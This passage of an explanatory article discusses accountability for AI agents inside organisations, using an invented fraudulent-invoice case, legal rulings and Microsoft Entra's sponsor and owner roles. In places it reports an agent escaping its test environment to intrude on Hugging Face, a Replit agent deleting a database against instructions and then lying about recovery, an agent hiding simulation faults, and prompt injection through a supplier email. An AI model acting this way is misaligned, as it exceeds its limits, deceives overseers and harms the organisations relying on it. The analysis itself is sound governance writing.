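# Who answers for an AI agent's actions inside an organisation: shared responsibility and central control

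## What it means to answer for an AI agent at work

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as those for sending payments or changing files. Companies and public bodies now run agents that pay invoices, edit records, change code and deal with customers, often across several departments. When an agent does harm, the organisation that runs it is usually legally responsible. Inside the organisation, somebody has to explain what happened and take the consequences, but no common rule determines who. Organisations also disagree on whether one central team should keep a list of all the agents, monitor them and be able to stop them.

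Suppose a company's AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice. The agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day, comparing each with the purchase order and the delivery record before paying it. The finance department uses the agent, the IT department built it on an outside vendor's platform, and the security team issued its login credentials for the payment system.

### How an agent differs from software and from staff

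There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to deploy agents. IMDA describes what an agent can do in terms of its action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on the systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to pursue its goal. The payment agent's action-space includes sending money out of the company, which is hard to undo. Its autonomy depends on how tightly IT scripted the work. IMDA notes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy, so the difference between an agent and ordinary software is one of degree.

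How much an agent decides for itself matters once something has gone wrong. Conventional payment software releases money when an invoice meets conditions that a person wrote. After a bad payment, an investigator can find the faulty condition and, usually, its author. An agent may instead have changed a supplier's account number because it read an email about a new bank account. People wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, but nobody specified that it should make that change.

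In choosing its own steps, the payment agent is more like a clerk than a spreadsheet. But a clerk normally works in one department under one manager, while the agent draws on purchasing's orders, the warehouse's delivery records and finance's money, and no single manager oversees the whole process. According to IMDA, login systems typically assume one individual behind each identity and have difficulty when an agent acts for several people with different permissions.

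When an organisation delegates authority to a person, the prospect of later consequences influences that person's decisions. A clerk, for example, knows that approving a suspect invoice could lead to dismissal. An AI agent has no such stake in its decisions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Engineers can retrain an agent, take away its tools or switch it off, but those measures change the system after it has acted. Any consequences that could serve as a deterrent fall on the people and the organisation around the agent.

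DeBardeleben gives an example from scientific computing in which an agent must rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong, but either change hides evidence the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would be risking their career. The agent may predict that the change will hide the fault and still make it if its deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, can make such shortcuts rarer through training. DeBardeleben regards it as essential, but it gives the agent no stake in the outcome.

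One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device to account either. Courts and regulators pursue the people who design and use it, and perhaps that is enough. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but adds that legal liability can affect the agent only through controls the organisation builds beforehand: narrow permissions, a second approval for risky actions, a record, and a way to stop the agent. Without these controls, liability determines who pays after a failure but does nothing to prevent it. Another objection is that future systems might come to care about penalties. DeBardeleben answers that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that building in such preferences could give them a reason to resist shutdown or conceal defects.

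This argument is conceptual and does not measure how much deterrence affects behaviour. DeBardeleben grants that deterrence often has little effect on people and that many AI systems will outperform many humans, so an agent that punishment cannot deter might still pay fewer false invoices than a tired clerk. Even so, disciplining someone over the payment agent helps only if that person could have limited it, ordered a second check or switched it off.

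There are usually people who can answer for an agent's actions, even when nobody directed the individual steps. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to calling this a model that "went rogue". OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals of hacking tasks and relied on containment that failed.

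### Responsible, accountable, liable

These words overlap in everyday use, and the OECD warns in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that their meanings also vary across languages and cultures. Distinguishing them is useful when discussing an agent at work.

People are responsible for an AI agent when they have a task to carry out in its operation, and several people can be responsible for different parts. In the invented company, IT keeps the agent working, security protects its credentials, and finance maintains the list of approved suppliers. The accountable person has to explain the outcome and bear the consequences, whoever did the work. For example, the finance director is accountable if the board asks the director to explain where the money went and cuts the director's bonus over it, even if the director never handled the invoice.

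Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. It usually falls on the organisation and sometimes on a person, as under rules that give senior managers in some financial firms personal duties. If the fraudster posed as a genuine supplier, the company will normally still owe that supplier its money, whether or not anyone works out who was at fault for the payment.

As the invented company stands, then, three departments have tasks and the company has the debt. Nobody has the duty to explain the payment.

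### The organisation answers to outsiders

The starting point for accountability to people outside the organisation is fairly clear. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It also suggests how teams might divide the work.

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided largely in favour of the passenger, Jake Moffatt. In November 2022 Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but could not get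 the partial refund. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It owed C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

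The ruling carries less formal weight than its fame suggests because, as Business Law Today acknowledges, it is a small-claims decision from a tribunal, not a court. The chatbot also only gave out information, whereas the payment agent moves money. Still, lawmakers and lawyers elsewhere have reached much the same position. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement on AI harms under English law. Its premise, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so responsibility has to go to someone with legal personality.

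American courts have settled less. *Agentic AI Part II*, on Mondaq, argues that judges are unlikely to treat an agent as a legal person and will probably ask whether the person or company that deployed it had authorised the conduct. An agent's statements to customers may count as the company's own. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an October panel in Washington that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*.

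The invented company could try to pass the loss on to its platform vendor, since the California statute still lets a defendant present evidence of another party's share of the fault. Its contract with the vendor may make that harder. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest builders of agents now has terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes the underlying problem as a long chain of model builder, toolmaker, platform, cloud host and deploying business, in which each party controls only a part.

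A company's liability to a customer doesn't settle who is responsible inside the company. The customer could claim against Air Canada itself, so the tribunal had no need to ask which department managed the chatbot's answers, or who should have noticed that they contradicted the bereavement page.

### How blame disappears, and how it lands on the wrong person

The difficulty inside organisations is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result, as Thompson writes in *Restoring Responsibility*, a later collection that opens with the essay. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation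 as a whole, and Thompson accepts neither response. A leader who announces "I accept full responsibility" often suffers little for it and ends the inquiry. Blaming the whole organisation treats everyone as equally guilty or equally excused, regardless of what each person did.

Thompson would rather hold individuals responsible to the extent that they helped to cause the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. ("Responsible" here means having contributed to the result, which is broader than having a task.) In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that more people meet these conditions than one might expect. This is partly because a failure can be described narrowly. No single person is responsible for the company paying a fraudulent invoice, but one person may well be responsible for the fact that nobody phoned the supplier to confirm the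 new bank account. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks. A competent manager need not have foreseen this particular fraud, only that false invoices arrive from time to time and that somebody should check for them.

Even so, the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation is set up, so that if the structure fails again, everyone knows whom to ask. Thompson admits the irony that this involves even more people, though their duties are more exactly defined.

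Thompson was writing about officials. An AI agent, unlike an official, cannot answer for what it does, even though here it took the last step before the money was sent. Its share of the blame can be lost or shift to a person close to the event.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the second possibility. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and control passed abruptly from the autopilot to the crew. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours largely monitoring automation, and the crew failed to recover from a stall.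 American news reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The certification rules also treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilot could have failed.

The payment case could easily end the same way. IT shows that the agent ran as specified, security shows that the credentials were valid, and the vendor shows that its platform was up. The finance clerk who happened to be looking after the agent's queue that afternoon is then left to answer for the payment.

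Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Elish writes about mostly American public perceptions of blame in a handful of well-known accidents, so the article cannot show how often people end up as crumple zones. Such people are not always blameless, either. The Air France pilots mishandled the stall, and the clerk may have ignored a warning.

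Some people think every agent needs a single accountable owner, so that departments cannot each deny responsibility. They disagree about whether that owner should be in the business function, which here means finance, or in IT. Others would divide accountability among several roles, with each answering for the part of the agent it controls. A third view, which concerns management more than blame, is that one central team should register and monitor every agent and be able to stop it, whoever answers for it. An organisation could combine this with either of the other two approaches.

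## The case for a single owner: the business function or the IT department

Supporters of a single accountable owner tend to focus on what happens when an agent fails. AvePoint's *From Prototype to Production* (2026) points out that a steering committee will not get up at 2 a.m. to repair a failed process or decide whether to undo the latest release. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, accepts that committees can review agents, but it wants each agent's owner to be a real person with the authority to make decisions about it and the money to keep it running. A department's name or a shared mailbox is not enough, it argues, because shared ownership leaves nobody responsible for the outcome.

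Some governments have reached a similar position. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has updated its AI policy to require public agencies to keep an internal register of the AI uses the policy covers and assign an accountable owner to each. With such a rule, everyone knows whom to ask after a failure, but the rule doesn't specify whether the owner of a payment agent should work in finance or in IT.

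### The business view

Hypatos, which sells agents for processing invoices, argues that the owner should be in the business function. *The GPO Is Now the Most Important Role* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a webinar poll in which most attendees said that IT owned AI agents in their organisation. Hypatos's chief executive, Uli Erxleben, responded: "It is not the IT and platform team. Absolutely incorrect thinking."

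Erxleben's reasoning begins with the work instructions that an invoice agent follows. IT can build the platform, but these instructions, written in ordinary language, cover things that finance staff know and IT staff generally don't: how to treat an invoice that has no purchase order, which tax applies when goods cross a border, and when to pass a case to a person.

This knowledge is especially important for handling exceptions. Most of the payment agent's 400 daily invoices will match their orders and deliveries. A few won't, perhaps because a supplier has changed banks or the warehouse recorded a delivery late. Whether to pay, wait or ask depends on the supplier's history and on what a late payment would cost. AvePoint similarly distinguishes access rights from decision rights. Technical staff can give an agent access to the supplier records, but the managers accountable for the process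 have to decide whether it should change a supplier's bank details on its own.

Finance also gets lower costs and faster payments from the agent. If IT had to answer for the bad payments, finance could press for looser checks and keep the savings. Erxleben wants process owners' bonuses to depend on how well the automation works, which would at least cost them money when it fails. Hans Schut of KPMG Netherlands drew a similar lesson from earlier office software robots, which followed fixed scripts: "the business team is responsible for the output".

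The consultancy Inteq Group compares the arrangement with ordinary delegation. A process owner remains answerable for an agent that acts within the authority it was given, just as a manager remains answerable for a decision made by someone they delegated to. The comparison works well for routine payments, but it helps less with the fraudulent payment if nobody had decided whether the agent was allowed to change a supplier's bank account. A business owner therefore has to set the limits of the agent's authority before it starts work.

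Choosing an owner within the business is also difficult, because the payment agent relies on purchasing and the warehouse as well as finance. Many large companies have a global process owner, who oversees a process such as paying suppliers across the whole group. Fletcher admits that this is often "a title without teeth", because local units keep the real authority over how they work. This matters more with an agent, since a flaw in its instructions affects every transaction it handles. Fletcher therefore wants the process owner to have binding authority, with support from top management. BCG, another consultancy, also expects companies to move towards a "unified process owner" who is accountable for the result from end to end. The invented company has no such person, and the finance director is the nearest equivalent.

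### Accountability for whoever gave the order

The consultancy Bain says every action an agent takes must trace back to the person who authorised it, and "that person is accountable for what the agent does". It also recommends that every agent have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, for a limited time.

Bain's rule is easy to apply when someone gives an agent a specific task. If a buyer tells an agent to order 50 laptops, the buyer answers for the order. But the payment agent works all day under standing instructions, and nobody specifically authorised the fraudulent payment. The finance director may have approved the agent's launch, a manager under the director agreed that it could update supplier records, and security issued the credentials it used.

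Bain also recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions after the agent has stated its plan. If a clerk had clicked "confirm" on this payment, a literal reading of the rule would make the clerk accountable, even if the screen showed only a familiar supplier's name and a plausible amount. The clerk would then be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. It makes more sense to trace the payment to whoever decided that the agent could change bank accounts and pay into them. To do that, the company has to record who granted each power as well as who approved each transaction.

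Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) takes individual ownership furthest. Based on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, it predicts that every employee will become an "agent boss" who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Workers at every level would need to think like the chief executive of a start-up staffed by agents, and even entry-level employees would be managers from their first day. In a supply chain, agents would handle the logistics from end to end while people guided them, dealt with exceptions and looked after relationships with suppliers. The report mentions one start-up that gave a junior marketer AI to run whole campaigns instead of hiring a marketing chief.

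Microsoft sells agents and the tools for building them. One of its reports, which is mostly about productivity and careers, notes that society expects people to be responsible for the consequences of high-stakes work. Its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) is more explicit, predicting that people will increasingly direct the work, make the decisions and "own the outcomes".

An agent boss may lack some of the powers an ordinary boss has. The junior marketer can tell an agent what to do but may not be able to see its logs or change its permissions. Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), the post that introduced the idea of the agent boss, also announced controls that let IT staff enable, disable or block agents for particular users or groups. So an employee could direct an agent that only IT could block for other users.

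Checking the agent's work is another problem. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security firm eSentire says an agent boss's core skill must be "delegation with verification", which requires efficient ways to prove that the agent's output was good. The article cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK by Asana, which sells work-management software. Six in ten of those who managed agents said confidently wrong outputs made their jobs harder. The article concludes that agent bosses need systems to verify, trace and reverse an agent's work. In most companies, they would have to get those systems from IT.

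### Whether a business owner can understand the agent

An AI agent can act against its instructions, so a finance director who writes them carefully still has reason to worry. Bain describes a widely reported case from 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions. It then falsely told the developer that the deletion could not be undone. This case contradicts Fletcher's claim that an agent carries out its instructions exactly as written.

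The payment agent could fail in a similar way. Finance might have told it to hold any payment to a new bank account until a clerk had phoned the supplier. But Bain warns that a single paragraph planted in a supplier's email can redirect an agent if the platform does not separate the material the agent reads from the instructions it follows. The email about the new account might have contained text that the agent treated as permission to skip the call. A finance director who reread the work instructions would find nothing wrong with them, and knowing about invoices would not reveal the weakness in the platform.

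Supporters of the business view can reply that managers routinely answer for systems they could not build. A finance director signs off the accounts without knowing how to program the ledger, but does need usable evidence. Bain recommends a tamper-proof record from which a non-engineer can reconstruct the agent's actions, along with checks against the systems the agent touched, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own report. From such a record, the director could see that an email had arrived, that the supplier's account number had changed and that a payment had followed without a phone call.

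The director could also have required a safeguard without understanding the technical weakness, because fraudsters sent false bank details to human clerks long before companies had agents. If the payment system blocks a new account until a second person has verified it, the check works whether the email fooled a clerk or an agent. IT would have to build the block, but finance is well placed to ask for it.

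This reply is weaker when the cause of a problem has no equivalent in the older process. Bain notes that a supplier may update a model or tool without notice, and an agent that used to handle invoices correctly may then behave differently. A business owner would not know to ask about such a change. Unless IT reports it and explains what it could affect, the owner is relying on tests run before the update.

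### The technology view

The best-known slogan in the case for IT ownership comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who predicted at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2025 that every company's IT department would become the HR department of AI agents (Fortune, 2025). In October he said that he tells his own chief information officer (CIO), who heads IT, the same thing, according to *Jensen Huang says the future workforce will be a mix* (Ma, 2025). He added that Nvidia already had far more AI agents than people working on cybersecurity, and that new agents would need onboarding much as human recruits do. Nvidia sells the chips that many agents run on, so it gains if companies come to see agents as a workforce.

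The comparison with HR supports IT ownership less than it first appears to. An HR department recruits employees, keeps their records and helps to dismiss them, but a finance clerk's manager answers for the invoices the clerk pays. On this analogy, IT would register and onboard a payment agent, while finance would remain accountable for its work. *Jensen Huang Got It Wrong* rejects even that arrangement, calling IT management of agents "a bad idea" and accusing technology leaders of oversimplifying how organisations change.

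A better argument for IT is that somebody has to read the payment agent's logs, take away its permissions and stop it when it goes wrong. In the invented company, IT and security can do these things, but the finance director cannot. DeBardeleben's argument about deterrence supports making IT the owner, since punishing an owner who lacks those powers would do little good.

IT also controls whether the limits work. Bain argues that rules should be written into the platform that runs the agents, because a policy document applies only when somebody remembers to check it. Finance might require approval for payments above a certain sum, but that limit depends on the software that enforces it. The means to stop an agent and reverse its actions also depend on software. Bain regards them as worthless until somebody has tested them, and IT would normally run the tests.

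Speed is another reason to have a technical owner. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* reports a talk to Canadian technology leaders by Michael McCullough and Michael Ell of Improving, a firm that builds agents. An agent needs direction from people who understand the business and guidance from people who understand agents. The two groups are often on different teams, and McCullough said that each tends to wait for the other. If the payment agent processes its 400 invoices over an eight-hour day, every hour of delay lets through about 50 more. IT could stop the agent without finance's help, but IT departments can have disputes of their own. When the AI security company HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, 73% reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls.

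The job often falls to IT without anyone deciding that it should. CIOs typically oversee the first use of a new technology, as The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* notes, so they also deal with its early safety and governance problems. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* warns that a CIO who does not settle in advance who answers for an agent's work will answer for it by default. A formal appointment would at least give the CIO a chance to ask for staff, money and the right to refuse unsafe agents.

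### Responsibility without authority

According to the same article, the main weakness of the technology view is that an agent's work often runs through departments the CIO does not manage, so the CIO gets responsibility without matching authority. The invented company's head of IT could stop the payment agent but could not make purchasing keep better supplier records or decide how many late payments the company should tolerate to prevent one fraud.

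Executives outside IT may find this arrangement convenient. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, an account of a panel at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, reports that non-technical decision-makers often want their organisation's technology staff to bear the liability. Akira Bell, CIO and head of security at Mathematica, said that colleagues sometimes want her to have a "magic wand" to make AI easy for them and also to own the risk, but that the two "can't coexist".

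One answer is to give the CIO more authority. The CIO could refuse to launch the payment agent until finance had written rules for exceptions, and could suspend it without finance's consent. These powers would help with technical failures but less with business judgements, because a CIO who overruled finance on which suppliers to pay would be running part of finance without the knowledge to do it well. Finance might also have to wait for IT's approval before changing any payment rule.

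Chief information security officers (CISOs), who lead security teams, may be in an even worse position than CIOs. One survey suggests that 96% of CISOs have been given responsibility for AI governance, and another suggests that they rank only fourth in actual authority over AI security decisions. The surveys asked different questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 96% comes from Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026). Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries in July and August 2025 for Splunk, a security software company owned by Cisco. Almost all were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk also describes CISOs as sharing accountability with other executives and sitting on committees that vet proposed uses of AI, so being responsible did not mean being solely in charge.

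The fourth place comes from Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), which covers about 275 security and technology leaders at US companies with at least 500 employees. Acuvity (2025), a vendor of AI security software, first released the survey, and Proofpoint, another security vendor, now publishes it. Respondents chose who had primary responsibility for AI security in their organisation:

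| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| CIO or IT | 29% |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% |
| CISO or security | 14.5% |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% |
| Shared responsibility | 10.1% |

Proofpoint's question was about primary responsibility, though the company presents the answers as a ranking of who controls decisions. The gap between third and fourth place is only about one respondent. The results are consistent with Splunk's, because a CISO can have AI governance among their duties while the CIO has primary responsibility for AI security. None of the listed answers was a business function such as finance, so the survey doesn't show how many companies prefer a business owner. Both surveys were also about AI in general rather than AI agents, which only 6% of Splunk's respondents were using in their own security work at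 the time.

The surveys do support a more limited concern. Nearly all CISOs in Splunk's sample had some responsibility for AI governance, while companies in Proofpoint's sample varied widely in who had primary responsibility for AI security. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were also concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Making a CISO the owner of finance's agent could increase that risk without giving the CISO any say in how finance pays its suppliers.

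### The morning after the fraudulent payment

Suppose the genuine supplier phones the invented company at nine the next morning to ask where its money is. If the finance director owns the agent, the director first calls the bank to try to recover the transfer, then calls IT, because finance cannot stop the agent on its own. The director then tells the supplier when it will be paid and has clerks process the day's 400 invoices, starting with the most urgent. Other clerks check every bank account the agent has changed by phoning the suppliers on numbers from older records.

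By the afternoon the director has to decide whether the agent should resume work and under what limits. One limit might be that no payment goes to a new account until a clerk has confirmed it by phone and the payment system has recorded the confirmation. The director also has to explain to the board why finance let the agent change bank accounts without this check, and accept the consequences if the explanation is poor.

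If the head of IT is the owner, the agent stops within minutes. IT and security preserve the logs, remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records and look for the email that prompted the change. They compare the agent's account of its actions with payment system and bank records. Before the agent runs again, they test whether a similar email would fool it and ask the vendor whether the platform has changed.

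The head of IT will still need finance's clerks to find out which of the other changed accounts are genuine. The board is also likely to ask why the company let software send money to a new account without a phone call. If the reason is that finance wanted faster payments, the head of IT will be explaining someone else's decision, and the board will have to question the finance director as well.

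For this agent, finance has the better claim to be the accountable owner. The most important decision was to let money go to an unverified account, and finance was in the best position to weigh that risk against the savings. For an agent that installs security updates on the company's servers, both views would make IT the owner, because IT sets the goal, benefits from the work and can stop the agent.

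But the finance director needs a reliable way to have the payment agent stopped at once, at any hour. In SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), AvePoint's Dux Raymond Sy wants every agent to have one named owner, supported by a reviewer who regularly checks the agent's work, an approver for higher-stakes actions, and an escalation lead with the authority to shut the agent down.

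## The case for dividing responsibility among several roles

Others would divide the duties more formally than Sy does, because in most companies nobody both understands and controls an entire agent. At the invented company, finance understands the invoices, while IT and security control the software and credentials.

According to IMDA, the way agents work makes responsibility harder to assign. Different people deal with an agent at different stages of its life, which spreads accountability thinly, and companies usually assign duties around fixed workflows. A clerk who checks new bank accounts before each payment run has a clear duty as long as every invoice takes the same route. If the agent can update a supplier's account while processing an invoice, the money may leave before the clerk checks the new account.

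Dividing the duties also lets people check each other. Finance departments seldom let the same clerk add a supplier and approve payments to it, because one careless or dishonest person could then misdirect money without anyone else's approval. A finance director who wrote the payment agent's rules, chose its permissions and judged its performance could misdirect money in much the same way.

### Singapore's four groups

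In version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026, IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups:

- Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, what data an agent may reach, and how the organisation manages risk and escalates problems.
- Product teams, including product managers, designers and engineers, build the agent, test it before launch and monitor it afterwards. They also teach people how to use it.
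- Cybersecurity teams set minimum security measures and write secure templates for the product teams to adapt. They also look for weaknesses by regularly attacking the system themselves.
- Users attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

In the invented company, the finance director is a decision maker, IT is the product team, and the clerks who look after the agent's queue are users. After the fraudulent payment, the board could ask the director whether finance had permitted the agent to change bank accounts, IT whether it had tested the agent with a false email, and security whether it had considered that kind of attack. It could ask the clerks whether they had noticed anything odd and kept quiet.

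IMDA offers the list as an illustration, since organisations differ. The list assigns responsibility for tasks but makes no one accountable for the result. "Key decision makers" is too large a group to question about one payment.

The same version includes a more exact case study. PwC Singapore, part of the accounting and consulting network, built a system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. The user chooses the sections, and three agents working mostly in sequence draft them within seconds from PwC's templates and source material. PwC divides the duties among four roles.

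The use case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight. The Technology Risk Management Team assesses security and compliance risks and advises on controls, such as which data sources the agents can reach. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the system. The users, who are specialists in the subject, check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

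At PwC, the AI Factory is also responsible for noticing changes to the underlying models, which a business owner might never hear about, and for managing updates so that users don't have to.

PwC is describing its own system and gives no figures for errors or for how often reviewers reject a draft. Its case is also easier than the payment agent's, because a specialist can catch a bad draft before it does harm, whereas the payment agent sends most of its 400 daily payments without human review. A company that copied PwC's roles for such an agent would lose the protection of the fourth role and would have to rely more on limits and monitoring.

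### Sponsor, owner and manager in Microsoft's software

Microsoft has built a similar division into Entra, its system for managing logins and permissions. Entra Agent ID gives an AI agent its own account, called an agent identity, and lets a company assign people to it as sponsor, owner or manager. Microsoft says the aim is to separate business accountability from technical administration. Despite the name, an "owner" in Entra is a technical administrator, and the sponsor is closer to an accountable owner.

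| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Answers for the agent's purpose and for whether it keeps running | Configures the agent and manages its credentials | Has the agent in their reporting line |
| Required | Yes, at least one | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People, including guests, and some kinds of group | People, including guests, and software accounts, but not groups | Individual people |
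| Can | Disable the agent, delete it reversibly, change its sponsors and request access for it | Do all of this, change settings and credentials, re-enable or restore the agent, and delete it permanently | See the agents that report to them and request access for them |
| Cannot | Change settings or credentials, or re-enable or restore the agent | Administer agents they have not been assigned | Change, disable or delete the agent |

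According to Microsoft's developer documentation, an agent can have a manager only if it also has a user account, which lets it use services designed for people. The manager can't stop the agent.

Until September 2026, Microsoft's page on these roles was inconsistent about whether sponsors could re-enable an agent. One passage listed enabling agents among sponsors' powers, while another stated that owners, unlike sponsors, could re-enable them. Microsoft corrected the page on 4 September, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation. Sponsors cannot re-enable or restore an agent, and a sponsor who disables one by mistake has to ask an owner or an administrator for help. Microsoft corrected its instructions for users on the same day, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026).

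If the payment agent ran on Entra, the finance director, as its sponsor, could disable it alone but would need IT's help to restart it. This imbalance makes sense because an unnecessary stop delays some invoices, while a restart before anyone has found the fault could send out another fraudulent payment.

Entra is less strict about who the sponsor is. A guest can hold the role, so an agent's only sponsor could be an outside contractor. A group can also hold it, which gives every member a sponsor's powers. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups. The company could therefore meet the requirement by naming much of the finance department as sponsors, which is the kind of shared ownership AvePoint warns against.

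Any member of a group can disable the agent when the director is asleep, and the group remains when one person resigns. The company could name the director as a sponsor and add a small group for emergencies. However, if Entra fills the group automatically from staff records, a new member may have to wait up to 24 hours for the sponsor's powers to work, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Until then, that person might not be able to stop the agent.

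The default sponsor may matter more than any of these rules. When somebody creates an agent identity through an application and names no sponsor, Entra normally gives the role to that person. It makes an exception for system administrators, who would otherwise become sponsors of many agents they know little about. The consultancy Simform points out that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, accountability therefore "lands wherever creation happens". At the invented company, the sponsor would be an IT developer who has no say in which invoices finance pays. To avoid this, somebody has to make the finance director the sponsor, either when IT creates the agent or afterwards.

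Owners are optional, even though Microsoft warns that nobody is accountable for an agent's excessive permissions unless a company explicitly assigns both sponsors and owners. If an agent has a sponsor and no owner, the sponsor answers for its purpose, but only a general administrator can repair it.

### When a sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documents differ on what happens to an agent when its sponsor leaves the organisation. In both an overview of the system and its guide for administrators, Microsoft states that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so that somebody always answers for the agent.

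Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes an automated workflow task that transfers a leaver's sponsorship of AI agents to their manager. The task looks up the manager, finds every agent the leaver sponsored, adds the manager as a sponsor and removes the leaver. It works only if the leaver's record names a manager. According to Microsoft's setup guide, an administrator must also select the task when setting up a workflow for staff who move or leave.

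Simform concludes that a company is protected only if it has built the workflow. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and resigns in September. HR disables her account, but if nobody has set up the workflow, or if her record names no manager because her department head left in June, the agent keeps running and the person accountable for it no longer works there.

Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* gives yet another account. In it, sponsorship passes to the manager even without a workflow, and the agent keeps all its permissions, but nobody tells the manager that they now answer for it.

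The security company Semperis reports that agents can end up with no sponsor, for example after an administrator deletes the account of someone who has left. Entra's overview page counts these agents but misses those whose sponsor's account is only disabled, because they still have a sponsor listed. Semperis sells software that finds both kinds, so it has an interest in the problem, but its report suggests that the transfer does not always happen. A company that uses Entra would do well to build the workflow, include the notifications and try it with a test account.

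Even a successful transfer can give an agent to the wrong person. The finance director's manager is probably the chief executive, who would inherit a payment agent without knowing much about how it handles invoices. Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top would then apply. Naming a deputy in finance before the director leaves would be better.

Entra has some protection against neglect. If an administrator sets an end date for an agent's access, Entra reminds the sponsor as the date approaches, and the access lapses if the sponsor does nothing. The payment agent would then stop paying invoices, and suppliers would soon complain. Microsoft is also previewing policies that make sponsors reconfirm their agents periodically or require a minimum number of sponsors, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. Another preview policy disables agents after 90 days without activity,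 but it would not disable a forgotten agent that pays invoices every day.

### One name for each decision

Entra's roles cover an agent's account. A company also has to decide who answers for the agent's instructions, its updates and the money it loses. Companies often use a RACI matrix for this, a table with activities in the rows and people in the columns. The letters show who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. By convention, only one person is accountable for each activity.

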